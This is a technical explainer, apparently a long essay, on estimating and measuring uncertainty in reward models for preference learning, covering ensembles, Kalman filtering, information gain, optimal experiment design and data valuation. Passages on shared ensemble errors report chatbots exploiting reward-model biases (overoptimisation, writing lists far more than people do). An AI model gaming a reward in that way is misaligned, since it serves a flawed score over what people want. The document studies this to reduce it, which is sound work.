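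Epistemic neural networks build the variation into the network itself. They often use an idea from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which considers an agent that has never received a reward. An ensemble trained on that agent's experience might predict zero everywhere, and its agreement would look like certainty. The remedy is to give each member a fixed random network, the prior, which training never changes:

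reward of member k = base reward + learned correction k + scale × prior k.

Suppose the base reward is the same for two responses, and the priors put the first response 2 points ahead in one member and 2 points behind in the other. If labels show that it should be 1 point ahead, the corrections become −1 and +3, and the members agree. For responses unlike any in the training data, the corrections stay small, so the members still disagree because their priors differ. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a larger prior scale gives more variation at the start but takes more training to cancel.

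*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds 100 priors and 100 corrections to a reward model with nine billion parameters, forming an ensemble of 100 members. An input called the epistemic index selects one member, while an index of 0 selects the ordinary reward model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) trains this kind of network on the loss averaged over all index values. It also penalises large changes from the parameters' initial values to keep the members different.

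Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a Gaussian posterior but makes it small enough to store. The developer trains the network for 420 steps on eight labelled comparisons and records how the parameters move. A standard matrix method then extracts the 200 main directions of movement from this record. PreferenceEKF represents every plausible reward function as the trained network's parameters plus some combination of those directions, so the covariance matrix has only 200 rows and columns.

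An extended Kalman filter, a technique common in robotics for tracking a position from noisy readings, updates the posterior after each answer:

new mean = old mean + gain × (answer − predicted probability).

The Kalman gain is largest in directions that are still uncertain and that strongly affect the prediction. The same step shrinks the covariance.

The filter uses only the newest answer, whereas the other methods retrain on all the labels. This made the filter about five times as fast as an ensemble of five. On one simulated walking task, it had the lowest calibration error of five methods, although an ensemble had a better Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). These figures come from three runs.

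PreferenceEKF is sensitive to its noise settings. If it starts with too much uncertainty and assumes too little noise, it overfits after a few queries, and with the opposite settings it barely learns. Zhou and Biyik designed the method for a single annotator because a Gaussian has only one peak. None of the five methods predicted preferences well on labels from a crowd of people. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

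### Variance and information gain can disagree

The simplest way to score a query is by the variance of the choice probability across a method's predictions for it. The table shows this variance for the four reward functions from the earlier example, treated as ensemble members, and for two further queries with two members each. Each variance is the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by the number of members.

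| Query | Predictions | Variance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Warning | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.41 bits |
| Poem | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Opposite leanings | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.12 bits |
| Certain against leaning | 1.0, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.17 bits |

Variance and information gain rank the first three queries in the same order, but for the last two the order reverses.

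This is because information gain gives more weight to disagreement near certainty. In the last query, the annotator has a 15% chance of picking the response to which the first member gives zero probability. That answer would eliminate the first member and give a full bit. The other answer gives only about 0.02 bits, so the average gain is 0.17 bits. In the query with opposite leanings, neither answer can eliminate a member.

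The reversal depends on treating the prediction of 1.0 as certain. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the predictions of 1.0 and 0.7 become 0.95 and 0.68, and both queries have an expected gain of 0.096 bits. A developer who selects queries by information gain may therefore choose ones where the ensemble's members disagree only because some are overconfident.

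### How the methods compare

Most studies pick one uncertainty method and apply it without comparing it with others. *RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions: 20 heads on a frozen language model, 8 low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 samples, and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The dropout version uses a language model trained directly on comparisons and derives the reward from how much training changed the probability of each response.

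The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 training comparisons labelled by AI. They also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested everything on RewardBench. They started from Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

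Each method gives a response a range of plausible rewards, r̄ ± βu, where β is a chosen multiplier. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. Rewards of 3 ± 1 and 0 ± 1 make a confident prediction, while 1 ± 1 and 0 ± 1 do not. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons where the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share where it is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* combines them into one score:

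score = CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w),

where CT and CF are the two rates and w is the accuracy. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate. One is always confident, so its rates are 80% and 20%, and it scores 0.40. The other is confident less often, with rates of 50% and 5%, and scores 0.46.

The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but did worse than the heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Heads and the Laplace approximation both depend on a frozen embedding and did much better with a Skywork model, which raised accuracy and the confident-true rate. With a general Qwen 3 model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the language model itself. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

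This advice has a drawback for measuring epistemic uncertainty. Heads on a Skywork model can disagree where the newest labels don't settle the answer, but they all share what the model learned from the 26 million earlier pairs, including the mistakes.

The methods were similarly well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was typically below 0.10. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they favoured one response. The error of the upper and lower bounds on the predictions was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. This error counts only cases where the true rate falls outside the bounds, so a model could score perfectly by always giving a range from 0 to 100%. A low bound error therefore means little unless the model also has a good confident-true rate.

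*RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates improve a chatbot trained with the reward model. The researchers left this out to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the effects of later training.

### Shared errors

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal only the errors they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits each member's error into a shared part and an individual part. The shared part moves every prediction equally, so it doesn't affect the spread. Averaging more members reduces only the individual part.

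Suppose people prefer a short reply to a long one by 1 point, but every ensemble member overrates the long reply by about 3. With small individual errors, two members might put the long reply ahead by 1.8 and 2.2 points. Both would confidently predict the wrong preference. The expected information gain from asking people to compare the replies would be only about 0.003 bits, so the system would skip the question even though the answer would help correct the error.

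Pretraining is a likely source of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text, and then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when one reward model chose the best of many responses, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choices much more highly than those from a different run did. Agreement among reward models from the same run therefore reflected their shared pretraining as well as the quality of the response.

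Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles. The members of their ensembles shared one pretrained model, and they scored each response by either the lowest of the members' rewards or the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. This practically eliminated overoptimisation, where the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, when a chatbot's output was the best-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. But the "true" reward came from a larger reward model that had also generated the training labels.

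Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped less with human preference data. At the largest size, responses chosen by a single reward model for a summarisation task beat the original chatbot's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Even separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. In one dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the chatbot wrote lists about half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolated in the same wrong way to responses far from the training data. They thought dropout and epistemic networks might have the same problem.

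*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, adding more members makes behaviour converge on what suits their biased average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that the members' scores cannot reveal such a bias without outside evidence or extra assumptions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading AI judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. A correlation of 0.44 between every pair of judges' errors would be enough to produce this.

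Two recent robotics studies measured the effect in models that predict what will happen next. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), the ensemble members shared frozen features. After ten steps, their physical predictions had 2.6 times as much error for unfamiliar actions as for familiar ones, but only 1.2 times as much disagreement. After fifty steps, they disagreed less about unfamiliar actions than about familiar ones. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) replaced five heads on a shared network with five independent networks, which improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of two. However, the independent networks had 3.5 times as many parameters, and the test with equal capacity was too small to confirm an improvement.

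Gleave and Irving see a conflict between fine-tuning a pretrained model and using an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, both of which are meant to save labels. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to the original, which also makes the ensemble members similar to each other. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of a single large one.

### Checks before trusting an estimate

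Several inexpensive tests can show whether an uncertainty estimate is good enough to choose queries with:

- **Shift the level.** Add 10 to all of one member's rewards. The score of every query should stay the same. If it changes, the score depends on an arbitrary constant.
- **Add labels on one topic.** Uncertainty should fall on that topic and stay higher on unrelated ones. If it falls equally everywhere or doesn't fall at all, it isn't tracking what the labels cover.
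- **Compare uncertainty with error.** Human labels are too noisy to show the true probability of each choice. Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all their data and used its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. If the model that supplies the truth has the same pretraining as the ensemble, this test will miss the errors they share.
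- **Compare with a simpler score.** *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) recommends checking what disagreement adds to the confidence of the average prediction. In its simulations, disagreement alone found fewer errors than entropy for the same amount of review. That matters most for finding errors, since entropy is a poor guide to choosing queries.
- **Change the style of a response.** Turn a paragraph into a list, or pad it to twice its length without adding content. If every member's reward rises and the spread doesn't, the members may share a preference that people don't have.
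- **Ask people about unanimous predictions.** Take a random sample of comparisons on which all the members agree. If they all give one response a 90% chance of being preferred, annotators should choose the other about 10 times in 100. If they choose it 30 times, the members are confidently wrong together. An active learner would rarely ask about these pairs, so the developer has to set aside part of the labelling budget for them.

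## Measuring the drop in uncertainty after an update

Expected information gain is a forecast made before the annotator answers. Afterward, a developer can update the reward model and measure how much its uncertainty fell. This measurement is easy to get wrong because further training can lower the model's uncertainty even when the feedback adds no information.

### A before-and-after measurement

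A reliable measurement needs a fixed set of test queries and a control:

1. Choose a few hundred reference queries that resemble the ones the reward model will face in use, and keep them out of training.
2. Save the current reward model, including every ensemble member. For each reference query, record the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy.
3. Train the saved model on the new feedback for a fixed number of steps.
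4. Record the uncertainty on the same reference queries again.
5. Go back to the saved model and run a control update with the same settings and number of steps. Use either feedback the model has already trained on or new labels for randomly chosen queries.
6. Subtract the drop in the control from the drop after the new feedback, and repeat with several random seeds.

Suppose the average uncertainty on the reference set is 0.120 bits, and training on 500 selected new comparisons lowers it to 0.100. If the same number of training steps on old comparisons lowers it to 0.112, the new feedback accounts for only 0.012 of the 0.020-bit drop. If training on 500 random new comparisons lowers it to 0.103, selecting the queries reduced uncertainty by only another 0.003 bits.

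The number of posterior samples has to be the same for every measurement being compared, because small samples underestimate information gain. Zhou and Biyik used 5 models for their ensemble but 100 samples for every other method, so a drop in bits measured with the ensemble would not be comparable with one measured with another method. It also makes sense to measure a batch of feedback, because the effect of one comparison on a large model will usually be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

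Measuring uncertainty only on the pair the annotator labelled overstates the gain. Training pushes every ensemble member towards the same label on that pair, so their disagreement about it falls even if the label was a misclick. Suppose four members gave one response probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of being preferred, and all four give it 0.9 after training. Uncertainty on that pair has fallen by 0.53 bits. But if the members just memorised the answer, they will disagree about the next pair as much as they did before.

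*Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) separates information about a model's parameters from information about its predictions on a set of evaluation queries. The procedure above measures the second kind. The drop in uncertainty on a reference query, averaged over the possible new answers, equals the information that the new answer gives about the reference answer. A broad reference set also helps the procedure capture the full effect of feedback that generalises. Metz and colleagues expect a comment on a feature, such as "never invent a source", to change the reward model more than a verdict on a single step.

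### Why useful feedback can raise uncertainty

Suppose a reward model assigns probability 0.9 to a candidate that rewards brevity and 0.1 to one that rewards thoroughness. An annotator then picks a long reply over a short one. That choice had probability 0.1 under the brevity candidate and 0.9 under the thoroughness candidate. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the choice under that candidate. Both products are 0.09, so after rescaling each candidate has probability 0.5.

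Entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the entropy drop is −0.53 bits. Yet the answer was useful, since it exposed a confident belief as doubtful. The belief shift records this. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old posterior to the new one:

belief shift = Σ p_new · log₂ (p_new / p_old), summed over the candidates.

Here that is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits.

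| Annotator's choice | Probability of that choice | New probabilities | Entropy drop | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 0.82 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.37 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Long reply | 0.18 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Average | | | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

The two averages are equal, and both are the expected information gain. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, prove this in general, calling the entropy drop "information gain" and the belief shift "surprise". They also prove that only the entropy drop adds up over successive answers. Suppose that after choosing the long reply, the annotator sees a similar pair and picks the short one, which returns the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy drops are −0.53 and +0.53 bits, which sum to zero, as they should when the posterior ends up where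 it started. The belief shifts are 0.74 and 0.53 bits, which sum to 1.27.

No measure avoids this trade-off. In *The amount of information that y gives about X*, Blachman (1968) showed that, for a single outcome, requiring additivity leads to the entropy drop. Requiring either that the measure never be negative or that it not depend on the choice of coordinates leads to the belief shift. The choice of coordinates matters for continuous weights, because the entropy drop for a weight generally differs from the entropy drop for its logarithm, while the belief shift is the same for both. Blachman considered the belief shift more useful.

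The entropy drop is better for measuring a whole labelling campaign, because the total doesn't depend on how the answers are grouped. The belief shift is better for judging a single answer, especially one that contradicts the model. For example, an answer that changes probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.75 and 0.25 has an entropy drop of zero and a belief shift of 0.79 bits. Neither measure shows whether an answer is a correction or a misclick.

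### When the average drop is negative

Lindley knew that a surprising result can leave an experimenter less certain. Discussing this passage, Gureckis Lab adds that the average drop in entropy is guaranteed to be non-negative only if answers arrive as often as the model predicts. In the example, the model predicts that the long reply will win 18% of the time. If the thoroughness candidate is correct, the long reply wins 90% of the time, and the first answer raises entropy by 0.44 bits on average. The average belief shift is 0.67 bits. A reward model that is confidently wrong should therefore become less certain at first, and a developer who discards feedback that raises entropy would discard the feedback that corrects the model.

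The same problem can affect the choice of queries. *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint, 2014) describes a learner choosing between two hypotheses about a curve. By chance, the first two observations raised the probability of the wrong hypothesis to about 90%. Minimising expected entropy then led the learner to sample near the points it already had, where a new observation would probably confirm the mistake.

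The proposed remedy is to select queries by the expected divergence in the opposite direction, which weights the logarithms by the old probabilities instead of the new ones. In the brevity example, this divergence averages 0.25 bits. Using the belief shift defined above would not have helped, because its expected value equals that of the entropy drop, so it ranks queries identically.

A forecast can also miss the measured drop because the posterior is only approximate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats BALD, the usual calculation of expected information gain, as an imperfect estimate of both the true expected gain from the next answer and the fall in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. In its experiments, BALD tended to estimate the fall from unlimited data less accurately than total predictive entropy did, but was still better for choosing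 training data. A score that forecasts the drop poorly can therefore still be useful for choosing queries.

### The drop for a linear reward head

If the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed embedding, a short formula gives the drop without any retraining. The last-layer Laplace approximation represents the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. Let d be the difference between the embeddings of two responses. The derivation has four steps:

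1. Before the update, the variance of the reward difference between the responses is v = dᵀH⁻¹d.
2. A comparison with predicted probability p adds p(1 − p) · d dᵀ to H.
3. This is a rank-one change, meaning that it affects H along a single direction. The Sherman-Morrison formula for inverting such a matrix gives

   new variance = v / (1 + p(1 − p)v).

4. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix. The determinant shrinks by the same factor, so

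   entropy drop = ½ log₂ (1 + p(1 − p)v) bits.

Suppose v is 4, so the reward difference has a standard deviation of 2 points. If p is 0.5, the comparison halves the variance to 2, for a gain of 0.50 bits. If p is 0.95, the variance falls only to 3.36 and the gain is 0.13 bits.

The same algebra shows how much the drop in variance for the labelled pair overstates the drop for other pairs. If the reward difference for a reference pair has correlation ρ with that of the labelled pair, its percentage drop in variance is ρ² times the labelled pair's. With a correlation of 0.3, halving the labelled pair's variance reduces the reference pair's variance by only 4.5%.

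These figures are approximate, and the error can be large. For v = 4 and p = 0.5, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.50 bits, but averaging over the full Gaussian gives 0.33. When p is 0.5 and v is above 12, the formula gives more than 1 bit, which no query with two answers can yield on average. The formula is safer for ranking comparisons than for counting bits.

A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't include the annotator's answer. Since p(1 − p) is the same whichever response wins, the calculated drop is the same too. Kirsch and Gal's 2022 paper shows that for such models, selecting queries with this approximation works as well as selecting them with the labels already known. The Kalman filter in Zhou and Biyik's method is similar, because the step that shrinks the covariance uses the prediction, not the answer. A drop calculated this way can be predicted before anyone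 answers, so it isn't evidence of the answer's quality.

The belief shift does depend on the annotator's answer, because it includes how far the weights moved. For the pair with p = 0.95, a single Newton step on the weights gives a belief shift of about 0.02 bits if the annotator picks the favoured response and 1.8 bits if they pick the other.

If the developer retrains the head and recalculates H, the answer also affects the variance. A surprising answer pulls predictions towards 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, so earlier comparisons on the same feature count for more and the calculated uncertainty falls further. With the two candidates, a surprising answer raised uncertainty instead. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent a belief split between brevity and thoroughness.

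### Fisher information and D-optimal design

The matrix that a batch of comparisons adds to H is the Fisher information,

F = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ, summed over the batch.

The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely the comparisons determine the reward model's weights. Statisticians have long planned experiments to make this matrix large, and a D-optimal design does so by maximising its determinant. If the matrix also includes the information from earlier labels, maximising the determinant selects the batch with the largest entropy drop under a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the weights.

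The determinant accounts for overlap between queries. For two identical comparisons with v = 4 and p = 0.5, the first gives 0.50 bits and the second gives 0.29, because the first has already reduced the variance to 2. An approximation that takes less computation replaces the determinant with the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). It assigns 0.72 bits to each comparison, or 1.44 in total, so it ignores overlap, as scoring queries separately does.

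An A-optimal design minimises the total variance of the weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over the pool the queries come from. According to *Towards the D-Optimal Online Experiment Design for Recommender Selection* (2021), D-optimality and G-optimality are equivalent for an optimal design. This classical result covers only the pool, so it doesn't guarantee anything about prompts unlike those in it.

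The best design is harder to find for comparisons because it depends on p, which in turn depends on the rewards the developer is trying to learn. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) therefore calls such designs locally optimal. In practice, developers use the current model's predictions in place of the true p, and these are least reliable at the beginning.

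In *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), D-optimal selection generally beat random selection on four datasets, though on one with just ten features it did so only for batches of fewer than 100. Selecting by mutual information sometimes beat D-optimal selection but took 100 to 1,000 times as long.

*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a whole language model. It replaces the embedding difference d with the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, which shows how each parameter affects the comparison. A matrix of past gradients lowers the score of any pair that resembles earlier selections, and the method updates this matrix after each selection within a batch. To keep the matrix small enough to store, the method takes gradients only for low-rank adapters and compresses them to, for example, 8,192 numbers. It also scales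 every gradient to the same length, because longer texts produce smaller gradients and it would otherwise favour short replies. Like the linear formula, the matrix does not depend on the answers.

### D-optimal selection for language reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested eight ways of choosing comparisons in *Reviving The Classics*, later published as *Active Reward Modeling*. Their reward model was a small network with three hidden layers, which took embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B as input. They calculated the Fisher information for its last layer only.

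The prompts came from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, with 40,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which makes 22,500 possible pairs. They sampled 20,000 of these as candidates, had each method choose a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 to label, and retrained the network. An existing reward model supplied the labels and served as the ground truth. The tests measured how well the retrained network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

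Across five random seeds, D-optimal selection and a version that included earlier labels learned faster and varied less than the other methods. Both did better with smaller batches. The results appear as learning curves, without a figure for how many labels these methods saved.

For a Gaussian posterior, BatchBALD targets the same entropy drop as Shen and colleagues' method, but it did worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method is more robust because it treats only the last layer as uncertain, rather than applying a full Bayesian treatment to the network. If so, the estimate of uncertainty mattered more than the choice of objective.

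They argue that the best comparisons have moderate reward differences. Comparing a chess champion with a beginner teaches little about either. But two nearly identical responses also teach little, because their embeddings hardly differ. A single feature with a weight of 1 illustrates the balance. The information is then the squared contrast times p(1 − p):

| Contrast, equal to the reward difference | Predicted probability | p(1 − p) | Information |
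|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

With a single feature, the best pair is one where the model gives the favoured response a probability p of 92%. With many features, however, two responses can differ a lot and still have equal rewards, for instance if one is more accurate and the other more polite. Such a pair combines a large contrast with the maximum p(1 − p), so it teaches more than a pair with the same contrast and a moderate reward difference. A near-tie teaches little when the rewards are close because the responses are alike.

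Comparing responses to different prompts made every method more efficient, and selection by entropy gained the most. These gains may not carry over to human annotators. A reward model can score any two responses on one scale, but a person may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a poem. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes a single reward function across prompts and depends on a well-trained embedding.

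### Drops that do not come from better feedback

Longer training can lower ensemble disagreement without any new information, because linear heads that stopped training early have not fully converged. The control on old feedback shows this effect, because uncertainty there falls by nearly as much as it does with new feedback.

A change in regularisation can have an even larger effect. In the Laplace approximation, a weight that no comparison has tested has a variance of 1/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. Raising λ from 1 to 4 cuts the variance to a quarter, which lowers the entropy by 1 bit for every such weight. Retraining on the old labels with the new setting produces the same drop.

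Uncertainty may also fall because the reference queries have changed. For example, a developer might update them with replies from the latest chatbot that resemble each other more than the old ones did. Halving the contrast between two responses cuts the variance of their reward difference to a quarter, even if the reward model stays the same. The developer can check for this by scoring the old and new reference sets with the same saved model. Any difference in uncertainty between the sets then comes from the queries.

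Growing confidence in a wrong reward is harder to detect because the feedback does cause the drop in uncertainty. If annotators consistently choose longer replies just because they are longer, the posterior narrows around a reward for length, and neither control produces the same drop. MacKay's warning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* applies here, since the calculation assumes that one of the candidates is correct. Detecting the mistake requires checking the model's predictions against trusted labels from outside the training data. Suppose that before the update the model gives its favoured responses an average probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If the average probability then rises to 90% and the model is still right only 70% of the time, its uncertainty has fallen without any improvement in its predictions.

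## Measuring the effect on learning

A reward model can become more certain without predicting people's preferences any better. To find out whether feedback helped, a developer has to test the model on preferences left out of its training data. Repeating this test as feedback accumulates produces a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labels.

### Building a learning curve

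Five steps separate the effect of the feedback from other causes:

1. Set aside the test comparisons first. Their prompts should never appear in training, and nobody should use them to choose settings.
2. Put the training labels in a fixed order and cut nested sets from it, such as the first 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. Each set contains all the smaller ones, so only the added labels differ.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same starting model on each set, with the same amount of compute.
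4. Repeat every run with several random seeds, and plot the average and the spread.
5. Do it all again with the same pool of labels in random order. The gap between the curves shows what the chosen order added.

Giving every run the same number of training steps keeps the compute equal, but it repeats the smallest set of labels many times, and the model may memorise them. Making one pass through each set avoids the repetition but gives larger sets more steps. A developer who compares two orderings at the same number of labels avoids this trade-off, because both runs take the same number of steps.

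In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how reward models improved as the number of training comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons in place of human annotators. They added prompts in a fixed order, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained smaller reward models for one pass over the data. Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model judged the choices. The improvement over an average reply grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, the 60,000th comparison adds less than a hundredth of what the 600th added. The curve kept this shape when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

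This curve doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels, though. The model trained for one step on the smallest set, which covered two prompts, and for 500 steps on the largest, which covered 1,000. Wider coverage and longer training may both have contributed to the rise.

Label efficiency compares the number of labels at which two learning curves reach the same performance. Suppose a reward model reaches 70% accuracy after 3,000 labels in random order but after only 2,000 in a selected order. The selection's label efficiency is 3,000 / 2,000 = 1.5. This is equivalent to the 33% saving in labels that Melo and colleagues found on Reddit summaries. The ratio is worth reporting at several levels of accuracy, because two orderings of one pool end with the same labels, so their curves tend to meet.

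### Why a curve cannot judge one label

If a reward model is right on 70% of 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A label that corrects one test prediction raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Reducing the standard error to half that gain, 0.05 points, would take 840,000 test comparisons. Retraining with another seed can also change more predictions than the label did.

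Even whole selection methods can be hard to tell apart. If accuracy rises by 1 point each time the number of labels doubles, a label efficiency of 1.5 raises accuracy by only 0.6 points for the same number of labels. Testing both models on the same comparisons helps, because only those on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 5% of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, compared with 2 points for separate test sets. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's gain of up to 1.5% from removing harmful labels wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with a test set of 1,000.

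### Valuing batches and single labels

Let v(D) be the performance of a model trained on the dataset D. The simplest approach is to measure the value of a whole batch of labels B, which is v(D ∪ B) − v(D), and compare it with the value of a random batch of the same size. A few hundred labels may have a visible effect, but the result doesn't show which of them helped.

Leave-one-out retraining measures a single label d by removing it:

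value of d = v(D) − v(D without d).

To value every label this way, a developer has to train one model on the full dataset and another for each label, with that label removed. The test noise remains, and duplicates are another problem. Suppose two labels provide the same information, so accuracy is 72% with either or both and 70% with neither. Removing only one doesn't change accuracy, so both get a value of zero, although together they raise accuracy by 2 points.

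Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging a label's contribution over every set it could join:

value of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of labels, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the size of S. Each of the two duplicates adds 2 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets a value of 1. The values always add up to the total improvement. But the calculation needs a model for every possible set of labels, so it suits a few data sources better than thousands of labels.

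In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) showed how to value nine sources of comparisons by training 9 models instead of 511. Their method applies when a language model trains directly on comparisons, one source after another. If training is perfect, a given source changes the relative log-probabilities of two responses by the same amount no matter which sources came before it, so one can train on each source separately and add up the changes. In tests on four language models, the error from imperfect training was never more than twice the ordinary difference between two training runs.

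The values also depend on which model judges performance. Tamine and colleagues used three reward models as judges. The resulting values broadly agreed, but under one judge, two of the nine sources had values that differed markedly from those of the other seven.

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how the loss on a trusted validation set would change if the label had slightly more weight in training:

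influence = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the label, gᵥ is the gradient of the loss on the validation set, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A negative result means the label lowers the validation loss, though some papers reverse the sign.

| Method | Training runs for 15,000 labels | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Batch comparison | 2 per batch and seed | Helpful and harmful labels in a batch cancel out |
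| Leave-one-out | 15,001 per seed | Duplicates all get a value of zero |
| Shapley values | 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ − 1 | Unaffordable for single labels; changes with the performance measure |
| Influence functions | 1, plus a gradient for every label | Inaccurate when a label moves the model far, or when training stopped early |

Influence functions still take a lot of compute. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring 5,000 comparisons for a model with a billion parameters took about 10 hours, even with the Hessian left out.

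Zhang and colleagues also found that the highest scores did not mark the best data. They trained two small language models directly on the comparisons, divided the comparisons into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third. Training on the least helpful third raised the loss on test comparisons. The most helpful third lowered it at first, but then the models overfitted. Only the middle third brought steady improvement. They suggest that the validation set is an imperfect guide to what people want. Another possible reason is that scoring labels one at a time can put many that teach the same thing at the top. The test set had only 300 comparisons.

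### Why a label's value depends on earlier learning

A new label's influence depends on earlier labels, as the two-feature reward model from the Laplace example shows. After 100 comparisons that differed in length and none that differed in politeness, the entries of H were 26 for length and 1 for politeness. Suppose a new comparison and a validation comparison each differ by one unit of politeness, and the model gives each chosen response a probability of 0.5. Both gradients are −0.5, so the influence is −0.25. If the two comparisons differ by one unit of length instead, the influence is −0.25 / 26, or about −0.01. The politeness label has 26 times as much influence only because the model had already learned from the 100 length comparisons.

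Fully retraining the model would lower the validation loss on politeness by 0.18, whereas the approximation gives 0.25. The approximation is poor here because one label changes a weight that no earlier label had tested.

Gradient similarity, a score that takes less compute, leaves out H, so it gives the politeness label and the length label the same value. This may be why Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that the two scores mostly ranked the same labels as worst, but overlapped on the best ones little more than by chance. Gradient similarity was still better at identifying the helpful labels in their experiment, so including an estimated Hessian doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

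Earlier learning can also make a label more valuable. If an annotator prefers a reply that is both shorter and more accurate, a model that has already learned that length is irrelevant can attribute the choice to accuracy. Similarly, one of Tamine and colleagues' sources may change log-probabilities by the same amount in any position, but how much it improves the model depends on the quality of the model it is added to.

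Zhang and colleagues found that the same comparisons can help one language model and harm another. Their faster method scored 5,000 comparisons in five minutes and selected different data for different models, with more overlap between models in the same family. A price list for preference data would therefore have to state which model the data is for.

### Influence functions on human feedback

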